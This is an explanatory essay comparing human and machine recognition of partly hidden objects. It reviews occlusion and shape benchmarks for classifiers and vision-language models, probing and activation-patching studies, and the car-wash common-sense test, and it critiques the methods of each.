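In 2019, image classifiers were much worse than people at recognising partly hidden objects. Zhu and colleagues took 500 photographs of five types of vehicle and pasted two to four unrelated objects, such as animals and furniture, over each vehicle. In most of the pictures, 60% to 80% of the vehicle was hidden. The networks had been trained only on unobstructed vehicles. The best standard network, VGG16, correctly identified 94.7% of the vehicles when they were unobstructed, but only 62.6% when they were partly covered. People identified 93.3% of the partly covered vehicles.

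That human score is generous, though. Zhu and colleagues left out 5,359 of about 25,000 responses because they fitted none of the five object types or more than one. Counting all of those as errors would lower human accuracy to about 73%. But participants typed whatever they thought the object was, without knowing that there were only five possible answers, while the networks always had to choose one of the five. A fair figure for people therefore probably lies between 73% and the reported score.

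Zhu and colleagues also tried a compositional model, which recognises an object from its parts and their positions. The model uses small image fragments as evidence for parts such as wheels and licence plates, then uses parts in plausible places as evidence for a vehicle. If a car's boot is covered, the visible parts can still provide enough evidence to recognise it. This model reached 67.0%, the best machine score in the study. Adding a recurrent memory to an older network, AlexNet, had improved its accuracy on objects behind plain masks from 40.9% to 46.8%, but it did not help when real objects were in the way.

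Five years later, *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) compared newer networks on more kinds of object. The researchers assembled a dataset, Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), with about 88,000 images of 23 kinds of object. They cropped the images from videos, so most of the obstructions were real ones that the camera happened to record. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then learned the 23 categories from unobstructed images only.

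Twenty people each labelled 200 pictures from a set of 552. About seven people saw each picture, so the researchers could tell careless participants from those given hard pictures. They removed the two people who did worst relative to others on the same pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on this set.

| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
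| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Swin with Mixup (vision transformer) | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| CompositionalNet (compositional) | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 |

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and combines neighbouring regions layer by layer. A vision transformer links patches through self-attention, so it can connect visible pieces of an object on either side of an obstruction. Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of pictures, made little difference here.

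The best transformer scored 2.5 percentage points lower than people when up to half of the object was hidden, and 2.8 points lower when more than half was. Each level had only 184 pictures, so the larger gap amounts to about five of them. With a different sample, that gap could easily have been twice as large or have disappeared.

The choice of images probably also helped the networks. To separate the effect of occlusion from other difficulties, Kassaw and colleagues kept only fairly large, sharp images, setting the size and sharpness limits so that the top models would classify about 90% of the unobstructed ones correctly. On the full, unfiltered test set, the same transformer classified only 59.7% correctly when more than half of the object was hidden. People did not classify the images in that set, so it is unknown how much of this drop they would have avoided.

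CompositionalNet, a later model in the same tradition as the one that did best on vehicles, came last. It did poorly even when objects were fully visible, and its accuracy fell further than VGG-16's as more of the object was hidden. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that earlier tests had favoured such models by using few categories and simpler scenes. Recognising objects by their parts may still be a sound idea, but this version of it gave no special protection against occlusion.

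Networks that did better on clear pictures generally also did better on obstructed ones, which suggests that developers could improve recognition of partly hidden objects just by improving recognition overall. Kassaw and colleagues caution that this pattern may not hold for other models. Swin dates from 2021, and all the networks in the study were classifiers, so the scores should not be taken as estimates for the vision-language models of 2026.

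### Behind a fence

Swin's near-match with people depended on the kind of obstruction. Kassaw and colleagues use the term "diffuse occlusion" for cases where an object is visible in pieces through many small gaps, as it is behind a fence or leaves. To study it, they drew lines and grids over unobstructed pictures and compared these with solid grey boxes that covered the same share of the object. Swin did almost as well as people when large boxes hid the object, but its shortfall at the highest level of occlusion was about 9 points larger with lines and grids.

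A second experiment covered equal shares of the picture with squares of different sizes. Squares of 4 pixels or less impaired Swin's recognition more than people's, whereas squares of 16 pixels affected both about equally. Swin's patches are usually 4 pixels across. Large squares cover whole patches, which the network can ignore, but tiny squares partly cover almost every patch. Attention maps from a related transformer fitted this explanation, since its attention to the visible parts of the object weakened as the squares shrank.

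These experiments used drawn patterns. Each had only five participants, who labelled 50 pictures each, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The explanation could still matter for newer systems such as Gemma 4, whose patches are larger than Swin's. In a shrunken photograph, wire from a fence could easily appear in most of Gemma 4's patches.

### Texture, outline and the arrangement of parts

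Many of IRUO's categories are animals, including zebras and tigers. A patch of stripes is enough to identify a zebra, but a patch of white china could belong to a mug, a bowl or a sink. A network that recognises texture well could therefore perform almost as well as people on IRUO and still do poorly on the desk photograph, where the visible curve and handle matter more than texture.

Classifiers tend to rely on texture, as the pictures of cats with elephant skin showed. This may be partly because their training requires little else. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) cites work in which convolutional networks still recognised pictures whose overall shape had been destroyed. It also cites two studies suggesting that local information may be enough to solve ImageNet.

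Like texture, an outline provides local cues, such as the point of an ear or the bend of a knee. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, rearranged objects so that these features survived but the overall shape did not. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, put the pieces of animal silhouettes, which have no texture, together wrongly. This again impaired people's performance but not the networks'. Changes to training and architecture that were meant to make the networks more like the brain did not make them sensitive to how the pieces were arranged.

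Insensitivity to how parts are arranged may do no harm in ordinary photographs, because ears and knees are usually where they should be. The arrangement matters more when an object is partly hidden. If a handle is visible on one side of a laptop and a piece of rim on the other, an observer has to judge whether the two are in the right positions to belong to one mug.

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University reported a newer and much larger comparison in *iScience*, testing people against over 200 networks. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report, they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others became pieces of texture, such as fur, with no outline. A third kind showed many small copies of an object, which kept the inner details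 but removed the overall outline. When only the silhouette could identify the object, every network did worse than people. No network fully reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, but a network could miss that demanding standard and still recognise most of the silhouettes.

Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the German version of the story, mentions cats that were labelled "crossword puzzle". The fixed list of labels may be part of the reason, as with the meaningless patterns that networks took for familiar objects.

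Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, studied contour integration, the joining of separate pieces of an outline into one shape. At EPFL, a Swiss university, 50 people and 1,038 neural networks tried to recognise objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels, in highly fragmented black-and-white images. People could often name an object from a few fragments, while most networks did little better than chance. The networks that came closest to people had learned from billions of images. The task resembles recognising an object behind a picket fence, except that the experiment removed parts of the outline instead of covering them. The example of the mug and the bowl suggests that this makes the test harder, because the picture shows nothing that could have caused the gaps.

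Large models also did well on a test that isolates the arrangement of parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, which form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network that names both correctly must be using the arrangement, since the patches are identical. Among 86 models, the best included DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, which learned from images with captions. When the researchers prevented distant patches from exchanging information, the best models lost this ability. SigLIP is the image encoder in several vision-language models, so at least some of them start with an encoder that is sensitive to how parts are arranged.

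The older claim that networks put texture first needs qualifying. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports a test with 120,000 computer-generated images of objects covered in the texture of something else. When only the outer contour conveyed shape, five top-performing networks chose the label matching the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. In most of the remaining trials, they recognised neither. People identified the shape 87% of the time when asked for it, and the texture 56% of the time. Unlike the networks, people knew which property to report, but their accuracy on shape alone was still higher than the networks' accuracy on shape and texture combined. For these networks, weak shape recognition was a bigger problem than a preference for texture.

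### Learning from several views

Most of these networks learned from separate photographs. Someone who walks past the desk sees the mug emerge from behind the laptop. A system that learned from such sequences would get regular feedback on what hidden parts look like. Infants also seem to benefit from seeing motion, since they perceive a partly hidden rod as one object earlier in development when it moves than when it is still.

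In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested networks trained on sets of images taken from different positions in the same scene. The networks had learned to predict spatial information, such as the camera's location and the distance to visible surfaces, without being given special rules about objects. They matched human accuracy on a test of three-dimensional shape without further training for it, and their responses also predicted which trials people would find hard.

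This result weakens the claim that learning from images cannot produce human-like judgements of shape. It does not contradict the silhouette and contour experiments, because it concerns a different task. Comparing the shapes of objects from different viewpoints doesn't require a system to name them or to cope with anything blocking the view, so a network could do it well and still fail to recognise a mug behind a fence.

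The kind of visual experience may matter more than the amount. Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025) describes a study in which preschoolers recognised objects much better than state-of-the-art AI models. Preschoolers have seen far fewer distinct objects than the largest training collections have pictures, but they have seen many of those objects from all sides and partly hidden. Their brains also differ from AI models, so the comparison alone cannot show whether experience or biology made the difference.

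### Training data or architecture

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that a purely feedforward convolutional network will remain biased towards texture whatever data it learns from, because its architecture favours local patterns. On this account, only architectures that relate distant parts of a picture will fix the problem. The transformers' success with the anagrams and their lead on IRUO fit that position. However, training on images with misleading textures did make convolutional networks classify by shape, so data must have some effect even on them.

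Work on three-dimensional shapes suggests that a network's architecture also matters. Santa Fe Institute's *do deep learning models recognize 3d shapes in the same way* summarises experiments in which people and two networks identified objects from point clouds, which are sets of dots that mark an object's surface in space. People did well when the researchers removed many of the dots or distorted small details, but much worse when they scrambled the object's parts. Both networks matched people on intact objects. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* reports that once the researchers altered the objects, the accuracy of one network, the Point Transformer, declined gradually, as people's did, while that of DGCNN, a convolutional network, dropped sharply. The researchers changed components of the networks to find the cause, and they attribute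 the human-like pattern to hierarchical abstraction, in which successive layers summarise larger and larger regions of the object.

Comparisons between existing models often cannot separate the two explanations, because the models differ in several ways at once. DINOv2 has a different architecture from VGG-16, learned from far more images, and used a different training method, so any of these could explain a high score on the anagrams. The contour experiment has the same problem, since the networks with the most training data also tend to be large and recent.

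A better experiment would train several architectures on each of several image collections, with the same number of images and the same amount of computation. One collection could contain separate photographs of whole objects, another the same objects partly behind other things, and a third several views of each scene. The researchers would then test every network on silhouettes, scrambled parts, and objects behind boxes and fences. If every architecture came closer to human performance when trained on several views, the cause would be mainly the data. If one architecture did best whichever collection it was trained on, its design would be the better explanation. If an advantage appeared only with a particular combination of architecture and collection, both would matter.

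A comparison of networks should include how fast accuracy falls as more of the object is hidden, as well as the scores themselves. A network that drops from 94% to 77% loses 17 points, as does one that drops from 75% to 58%. The first recognises objects better overall, but neither copes better with occlusion.

Researchers could test more directly why Swin has difficulty with fences by retraining it on the same pictures with smaller patches and no other change. If it then recognised objects behind thin lines as well as those behind solid boxes, patch size would explain the difficulty. If it did no better than before, they could keep the original patches and add pictures of objects behind fences to the training data.

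## Working out what a scene hides

A classifier can recognise a half-hidden mug from its handle without understanding the scene around it. It doesn't need to infer that the mug continues behind the laptop, or that closing the screen would reveal a pen. Vision-language models answer in words, so researchers can ask them directly what a scene hides. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the models usually did much worse than people. But most of these tests also require counting, exact lists or precise locations, so a low score does not always mean that a model can't infer what is hidden.

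### Counting behind a box

Suppose a tray holds mugs in four rows of five, and someone lays a black card over four of them. Only 16 mugs are visible, but anyone who notices the rows can work out that there are 20. *CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of inference with 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as cans and bottle caps. A black box covers part of each photograph, and the task is to say how many objects there would be if the pattern continued behind the box. The test also includes 1,250 simpler, generated images of 5 to 15 dots or squares. It uses regular patterns because nobody could say how many objects a box hides in a random pile.

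GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, did best of the four models they tested, but it still made the kind of error that is easy to make with the tray. Shown a photograph of 20 bread rolls, some of them behind the box, it described a four-by-four grid and answered 16. The researchers score each answer by dividing the difference between it and the true number by their sum, so answering 16 instead of 20 is an error of 4/36, or 11%.

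On the photographs, GPT-4o's average error was 14.8% with the box and 13.3% without it, so most of the error came from ordinary counting. The box made more difference on the dots and squares, raising the error from 5.9% to 9.7%. Three students who tried 100 boxed images of each kind had errors of 3.8% on photographs and 0.9% on dots and squares.

Pothiraj and colleagues then gave the models object coordinates in text. When the question listed every visible object, GPT-4o's error on the boxed photographs fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. When it listed the hidden objects too, the error fell to 2.9%. GPT-4o could count a written list fairly well, but had trouble both finding the visible objects and working out how many were hidden.

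A system can have a low error on this test without inferring anything about hidden objects. CountGD, a specialised program that counts only visible objects, had an error of 10.3% on a subset of the boxed photographs, lower than any of the four vision-language models. Its accuracy on the visible objects more than made up for missing the hidden ones. The four models have since been replaced, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Giving a model part of the answer in words is still a useful way to find out which step of a task goes wrong.

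### Five kinds of question about partly hidden objects

CAPTURE hides objects behind black boxes, which don't resemble everyday obstructions such as a laptop in front of a mug. To get realistic pictures in which they knew exactly what was hidden, Liu and colleagues built O-Bench from photographs of fully visible objects. They used an image generator to make a second object that would suit each scene and pasted it in, usually covering part of the original object. They wrote 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 of these pictures and tested 22 models in mid-2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model with the highest overall score.

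| Task | Example | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether one object covers another | Does the sailboat hide part of the building? | 50 | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| Say whether an object is partly hidden | Is part of the bottle hidden? | 50 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Describe the whole object | Which description fits the complete sign? | 25 | 66.3 | 91.3 |
| Reason about the whole object | How many tyres does the truck have? | 25 | 51.1 | 84.0 |
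| Estimate the hidden share | Is 5–10% or 10–15% of the van hidden? | 25 | 32.5 | 79.0 |

Averaged over the five tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.2% and the three human volunteers 89.6%.

Many models tended to assume that nothing was blocking the view. Half of them said the bottle in the table's example was fully visible, when it was not. When the open models misjudged how much of an object was hidden, 61% of their errors were underestimates. This habit can cause further mistakes, because a model must notice that something covers the place where a handle should be before it can infer that the handle is hidden rather than absent.

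The models' average accuracy at choosing the right description also fell as more of the object was hidden, from 57% when less than a fifth was hidden to 37% when at least two fifths were. Some of this decline is unavoidable. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their overall scores by about five points, but they still scored far below people.

General knowledge helps more with describing a partly hidden object than with estimating how much of it is hidden. Someone who knows what wheelchair signs look like can often describe a half-hidden one without working out where its edges are. Estimating how much of a van is hidden takes both knowledge of vans and a fairly exact idea of where this van's outline would run. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than guessing at describing objects, but only slightly better than guessing at estimating how much of them was hidden. It may have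 learned what such objects look like but located them only roughly. It may also have been bad at estimating percentages, which is hard even when nothing is hidden.

GPT-4o chose the right description in O-Bench only 53.5% of the time, but *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (Yun and Yang, 2026) suggests that it had some usable knowledge about the hidden parts of objects. Yun and Yang asked GPT-4o how far a partly hidden object extended and what its missing part looked like, then passed the answers to an image generator, which drew the whole object. For the most heavily hidden objects in one standard collection, the overlap between the drawn outline and the true one averaged 75%, compared with 65% for the best earlier method. Part of the gain may have come from the fact that their system also tried up to three sizes for the object and kept the first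 that fitted.

### Removing, seeing through and swapping objects

A model could answer many questions about the desk photograph from a flat catalogue listing the laptop, the mug and the lamp and giving the position of each in the picture. To predict what would come into view if someone removed the laptop, it would also need information about which objects are in front of which. In *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?* (2026), Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma test this difference with 3,034 questions about generated pictures of cluttered rooms and tabletops.

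Three kinds of question concern hidden objects. They ask which partly hidden objects would become fully visible if a named object disappeared, which objects someone would have to remove to get a clear view of a named one, and what would be visible through a named object if it turned transparent. Other questions ask which objects have a visible reflection. The rest ask which objects to swap so that four named objects stand in a given order from left to right, without any collisions. Six models answered each question once, in May 2026 or shortly before, with reasoning switched on. Trained annotators marked all 18,204 answers. The table gives the percentage they marked correct.

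| | Remove an object | Clear the view | Make transparent | Reflections | One swap | Several swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 7.0 | 96.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 24.1 | 4.0 | 92.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-397B | 22.9 | 35.8 | 24.8 | 2.0 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 21.0 | 13.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 80.7 | 67.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 14.6 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
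| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.9 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 67.6 | 53.3 |

Scores ranged from 6% to 45% on hidden objects, from 1% to 7% on reflections and from 53% to 97% on swaps. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the models capture what a scene contains but not where its parts are in three-dimensional space.

Some of the difference in scores comes from the form of the questions. For a single swap, the model has to pick one of the six possible pairs among four objects. For a removal, it has to list an unknown number of objects from a picture with dozens of them, and the annotators gave no credit for a partly correct list. Suppose the right answer contains three objects and a model has a 76% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. It would get the full list right only 44% of the time, which is Gemini 3.1's score. A model could therefore be right about much of what is behind things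 and still fail most of these questions.

The marking was even stricter for questions about clearing the view. The prompt asks for the minimum set of objects to remove and doesn't mention order, but the marking rules also required the objects to be in the right order, so a model could lose the mark for a correct answer. The appendix that should define when an object counts as visible or hidden is unfinished, and describes only what it "will contain".

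The paper also reports no human baseline, in its main text or its appendices. Annotators wrote the answers and reviewers checked them, but nobody else tried the questions. People might miss an object or two in such crowded pictures, so without their scores we can't tell how much of the models' shortfall is specific to models. The paper also doesn't say how often reviewers disagreed with annotators, which would have given some idea of how clear the right answers were.

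The pictures came from an image generator, Nano Banana 2, which may not draw overlapping objects as a camera would record them. Annotators checked every picture, and Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the models handled swaps well in pictures from the same generator. This is good evidence that the objects were recognisable, but weaker evidence that the overlaps were drawn correctly, because a badly drawn overlap could spoil a question about hidden objects without affecting one about left-to-right order. The researchers plan to repeat part of the test with real photographs.

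The reflection scores are the lowest and the hardest to interpret. Each picture showed seven objects on a shiny surface, and an annotator had used Photoshop to erase two of the reflections. The correct answer was to name the five objects that still had one. A model that assumed everything on a polished table has a reflection would name all seven and be wrong, although on a real table it would usually be right. Even someone who knew that exactly two reflections were missing would have only a 1 in 21 chance of guessing which two. The low scores suggest that the models did not check each reflection, but they are weak evidence of whether the models understand how reflections work.

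Maheshwari and colleagues also tried Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google had trained further for spatial reasoning in robots. They tested it only on 200 questions that Gemini 3.1 had got wrong, and it answered 14% of them correctly. This low score doesn't show that the extra training failed to help, since the robotics model might have done better than Gemini 3.1 on the full set.

### Objects that are completely out of sight

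In most of these tests, part of the hidden object or its pattern was still visible. *SceneFunRI* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used real indoor scenes in which the relevant object was completely hidden. For example, the instruction might be to unplug the lamp on the side table, in a picture where furniture hides the socket. The model had to draw a box around the place where the socket should be. Its answer counted as correct if the box contained the whole socket and covered less than a quarter of the picture. The true locations came from three-dimensional scans of the rooms.

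The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 15.2% of 855 tasks right, while people scored 66.4%. Chen and colleagues do not describe how they tested people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The human score shows that the task involves some guesswork. A socket could be behind either end of a sofa, and a sensible guess at the wrong end counts as an error.

When the researchers told Gemini 3 Flash to ignore visible objects and consider only hidden regions, its score rose to 25.0%. They suggest that models have some ability to reason about hidden places but do not use it without prompting. But the model may simply have drawn larger boxes, which are more likely to contain the socket. That would explain why the corners of its boxes were further from the true ones on average after the new instruction. Hints about where such objects usually are had the opposite effect, moving the corners slightly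 closer to the true ones but lowering the score to 5.3%.

Video allows a fairer test of memory for hidden things, because the model can watch an object before it disappears. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic computer-generated videos to test object permanence, the principle that things go on existing when nobody can see them. It also tests other basic principles, such as that solid objects don't pass through one another. The videos come in sets of four, two possible and two impossible, and the same outcome is possible in one video and impossible in another. For example, an object's absence at the end is suspicious only if the object was there at the start. A model therefore has to connect what it saw before the view was blocked with what it saw afterwards.

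The researchers asked vision-language models whether each video was plausible. They also tested models that learn by predicting missing parts of videos, and measured how far each prediction was from what happened next. A larger error on the impossible video counted as surprise, much as longer looking does in experiments with infants.

People judged 96.4% of the main set of videos correctly. The best vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, where guessing would give 50%. On object permanence, one of the easier principles, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 64.4% and people scored 100% when the camera was fixed. The model scores are inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. Using a majority vote among three people also raised the human scores somewhat.

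V-JEPA, one of the video-prediction models, scored 98.3% on an earlier, simpler version of the test but 53.8% on the new one, where scenes are more varied and objects stay hidden for longer. V-JEPA processes only a short run of frames at a time, so it may fail because the object's last appearance has dropped out of its input. If so, it might still predict that hidden objects persist over shorter gaps. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show what current models can do.

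### Where the information may be lost

A wrong answer alone does not show which part of the model failed. The image encoder may not have recorded that one object was behind another, compressing patches into visual tokens may have degraded that information, or the language model may have received it and failed to use it.

Maheshwari and colleagues looked for the fault in the smallest of their six models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Its encoder divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a component called the merger then combines each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, which therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels. The most distant objects in the generated scenes were meant to be about 24 pixels tall, so a token could easily mix one of them with whatever stood in front of it.

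The researchers used a method called activation patching, in which they damage the model's input and then repair its processing at one point. For example, a model asked what would come into view without the laptop might wrongly begin its answer with "lamp", giving that word a probability of 0.60. The researchers replace the patches that show the laptop with random noise, and the probability of "lamp" drops to 0.20. They then run the damaged picture again, but restore the model's internal values from the undamaged run at one stage. If the probability rises to 0.56, the repair has recovered 0.36 of the lost 0.40, a recovery score of 0.9. Repeating this at different stages shows where a repair can bring the answer back.

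The researchers tested 17 stages of the model on 163 questions about hidden objects that it had answered wrongly. Recovery was close to 1 throughout the encoder, fell to between 0.15 and 0.30 at the merger, and returned to 1 at the first layer of the language part. They conclude that spatial information becomes inaccessible at the merger.

Their results do not support this conclusion well. Restoring information in the encoder brought the answer back almost completely, and that information has to pass through the merging step to affect the answer. The merging step must therefore have let through whatever the answer depended on. The dip may have a simpler cause. This model has a main merger and three additional ones, which pass on information from different depths of the encoder. The researchers repaired one merger at a time, so the other three could still deliver damaged information. Repairing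 all four together would test this.

The answer they brought back was also the model's own wrong answer. This helps show how the information behind a mistake travels through the model, but not where the information needed for the right answer was lost. Their results do fit a model that relies mainly on the object named in the question, because noise over that object changed the prediction much more often than noise over the area where the correct objects were.

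Maheshwari and colleagues also measured how the language part distributed its attention over the picture. The area with the correct objects received less than 5%. They describe this as well below chance, which they took to be a third because they had divided the picture into three areas. But the areas differed in size. If the area with the correct objects covered 3% of the picture, evenly spread attention would give it only 3%. The comparison should use each area's actual size and include questions that the model answered correctly.

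An older experiment points to the language part instead. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested models on very simple drawings, with questions such as whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. Four leading commercial models of the time averaged 58% over seven such tasks. To find out whether the encoders had recorded the answers, the researchers trained a linear probe on the encoder output of each of two small open models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network. If it can predict the answer for new pictures, those numbers must contain the information in an easily usable form.

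The probes were at least 99% accurate both before and after the step that converts the encoder's output for the language part. The complete models were right 73% and 84% of the time on the circles, and 33% and 38% of the time on the crossing lines, where guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. The information had reached the language part, which did not reliably turn it into correct answers.

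The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers had trained them on thousands of labelled drawings for exactly these tasks, while the language parts had no such training. The probes therefore show that the information was available, but not that it should have been easy to use without training. Another result also points to the language part. One of the two small models has a larger version with an identical image encoder but a much larger language part, and the larger version was far better at identifying which letter in a word was circled.

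Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also found signs that models can rely on familiar patterns instead of what is in the picture. When a drawing contained more than five overlapping circles and Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted them, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time. They attribute this to the Olympic logo, which has five circles. Similarly, a model might describe what is usually behind a laptop instead of what a particular photograph shows.

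The two studies examined different models and different kinds of information, so the evidence about circles does not settle the question about hidden objects. An encoder might record the gap between two circles precisely without recording which of two overlapping objects is in front.

### Telling a missing representation from a failure to use it

Researchers could apply the probe method to hidden objects. They would train probes on the encoder's output, the visual tokens and several layers of the language part to tell which of two overlapping objects is in front, then test them on new scenes with unfamiliar objects. If the probes worked on the encoder's output but not on the visual tokens, compression would be the likely cause. If they worked at every stage while the model still answered wrongly, the model would have the information but fail to use it. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because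 the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

To help resolve such cases, researchers could keep the encoder and merger fixed and train only the language part on questions about which objects are in front of others. If the model then did well on new kinds of scenes, the visual tokens must already have contained enough information. If it did not, researchers could train the encoder and merger as well, or give the model more tokens for the same picture, and see whether that helped.

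Researchers could test a model's reasoning separately from its vision by giving it the facts in words, as Pothiraj and colleagues did with coordinates. The text would state which objects overlap and which one is in front in each case, then ask the question about removing the laptop. If the model still gave the wrong list, better vision alone would not solve the problem.

Activation patching would be more informative with pairs of pictures. One might show a mug behind the laptop and the other a bowl in the same place, with everything else unchanged and enough of each object visible to tell them apart. As the model processes the bowl picture, researchers could replace its internal numbers for that area with those from the mug picture, one stage at a time, and check whether the answer changes from "bowl" to "mug". This would trace the information behind a correct answer. They could also look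 for pairs in which the model gets one picture wrong, and check whether copying in the numbers from the other picture at any stage corrects the answer.

All these tests are harder to interpret when the object is completely hidden, because a single photograph contains no direct trace of it. A probe that predicts a mug behind a laptop may only have learned that mugs are common on desks. Video avoids this problem. In one clip, someone could put a mug behind the laptop, and in another, someone could take the mug away, with both clips ending on identical frames. If a probe could distinguish the clips using only the model's processing of those final frames, the model would have retained information about the mug. If the model then gave the same answer to "What is behind the laptop?" for both clips, it would be failing to use that information.

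## Everyday reasoning and unstated conditions

Models can also fail to use information when no picture is involved. When someone asks for advice without stating a condition that most people would take for granted, the model may give advice that ignores it. Either the model never learned the relevant fact, or it learned the fact but didn't apply it. For the simplest questions, most of the evidence from 2026 points to the second explanation. But a common flaw in the tests makes it easy to mistake a lucky choice for a correctly applied condition.

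### The car-wash question

On 15 February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although he would need the car there to wash it.

Four days later, Wunderlich reported a larger trial in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, written for Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one service. When asked once, 11 of the 53 models chose driving. When asked ten times each, five chose it every time, 15 chose it sometimes and 33 never did. The wrong answers typically recommended walking because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

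Some of the right answers were based on reasoning unrelated to where the car was. In the single trial, Perplexity's Sonar gave driving as its answer on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten-run trial, it gave the same argument every time, but its answer was to walk.

People got the question wrong more often than one would expect from the jokes about it. The data company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% correctly chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better. The participants may have answered quickly, so this baseline probably understates how well people do when they stop to think.

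John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a version of this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. They wanted machines to plan by logical deduction from written facts and rules. A rule can state what an action changes, for example that walking to a shop puts the walker at the shop. But planning also requires information about what the action leaves unchanged, such as the colour of the walker's house and the position of the walker's car, and nobody can list all of it. Later writers also used the name for the broader problem of how a system picks out the few relevant facts from countless others.

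*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) treats the car-wash question as a modern example of the frame problem. The question fits both versions of that problem, because walking moves the owner but leaves the car at home, and nothing in the message draws attention to where the car is. Language models don't work from a written list of rules, so the original bookkeeping problem hardly affects them, but they still have to work out which facts are relevant.

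### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, testing several sets of instructions 20 times each. Without instructions, the model never recommended driving. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. This follow-up almost gives the answer away, but using it probably still required some knowledge of car washes.

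Supplying more facts helped only a little. When the instructions stated that the owner was at home and the car was in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 30% of runs. When the instructions left out those facts but told the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it recommended driving in 85% of runs (17 of 20). It had described the task as something to do with the car in all 17 of those runs, and in terms of the person in the other three. The model seems to have failed because it didn't connect the errand to the car, rather than because it lacked a fact about either.

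The order in which a model gives its reasoning and conclusion may matter too. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave the same short instruction to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 runs. Jo then put the instruction inside an interview-coaching program's much longer prompt, which also told the model to lead with specifics. The success rate fell to 0% with one job applicant's profile and 30% with another's. In a separate trial, the model began with "Walk", then pointed out that the car had to get there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the short instruction, so it might have answered correctly anyway.

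*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) covers the same issue with a much larger test, SaliTrap. It contains 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that invite calculation. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not supply a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. These scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the test includes only requests that a strong model had already failed.

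In some answers, a model mentioned the problem but went ahead with the plan. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked each model only about the underlying fact. Each model answered correctly over 90% of the time. They conclude that models have the necessary knowledge but that the framing of a request suppresses it.

Their evidence supports this only for some of the failures. The researchers followed up on cases where the models had already mentioned the problem, so it isn't surprising that the models knew about it. A model is more likely to lack the knowledge when it never mentions the problem, and the researchers did not ask again about those cases. DeepSeek R1, for example, failed about 76% of the requests, but only 16% of its answers were of the kind they followed up.

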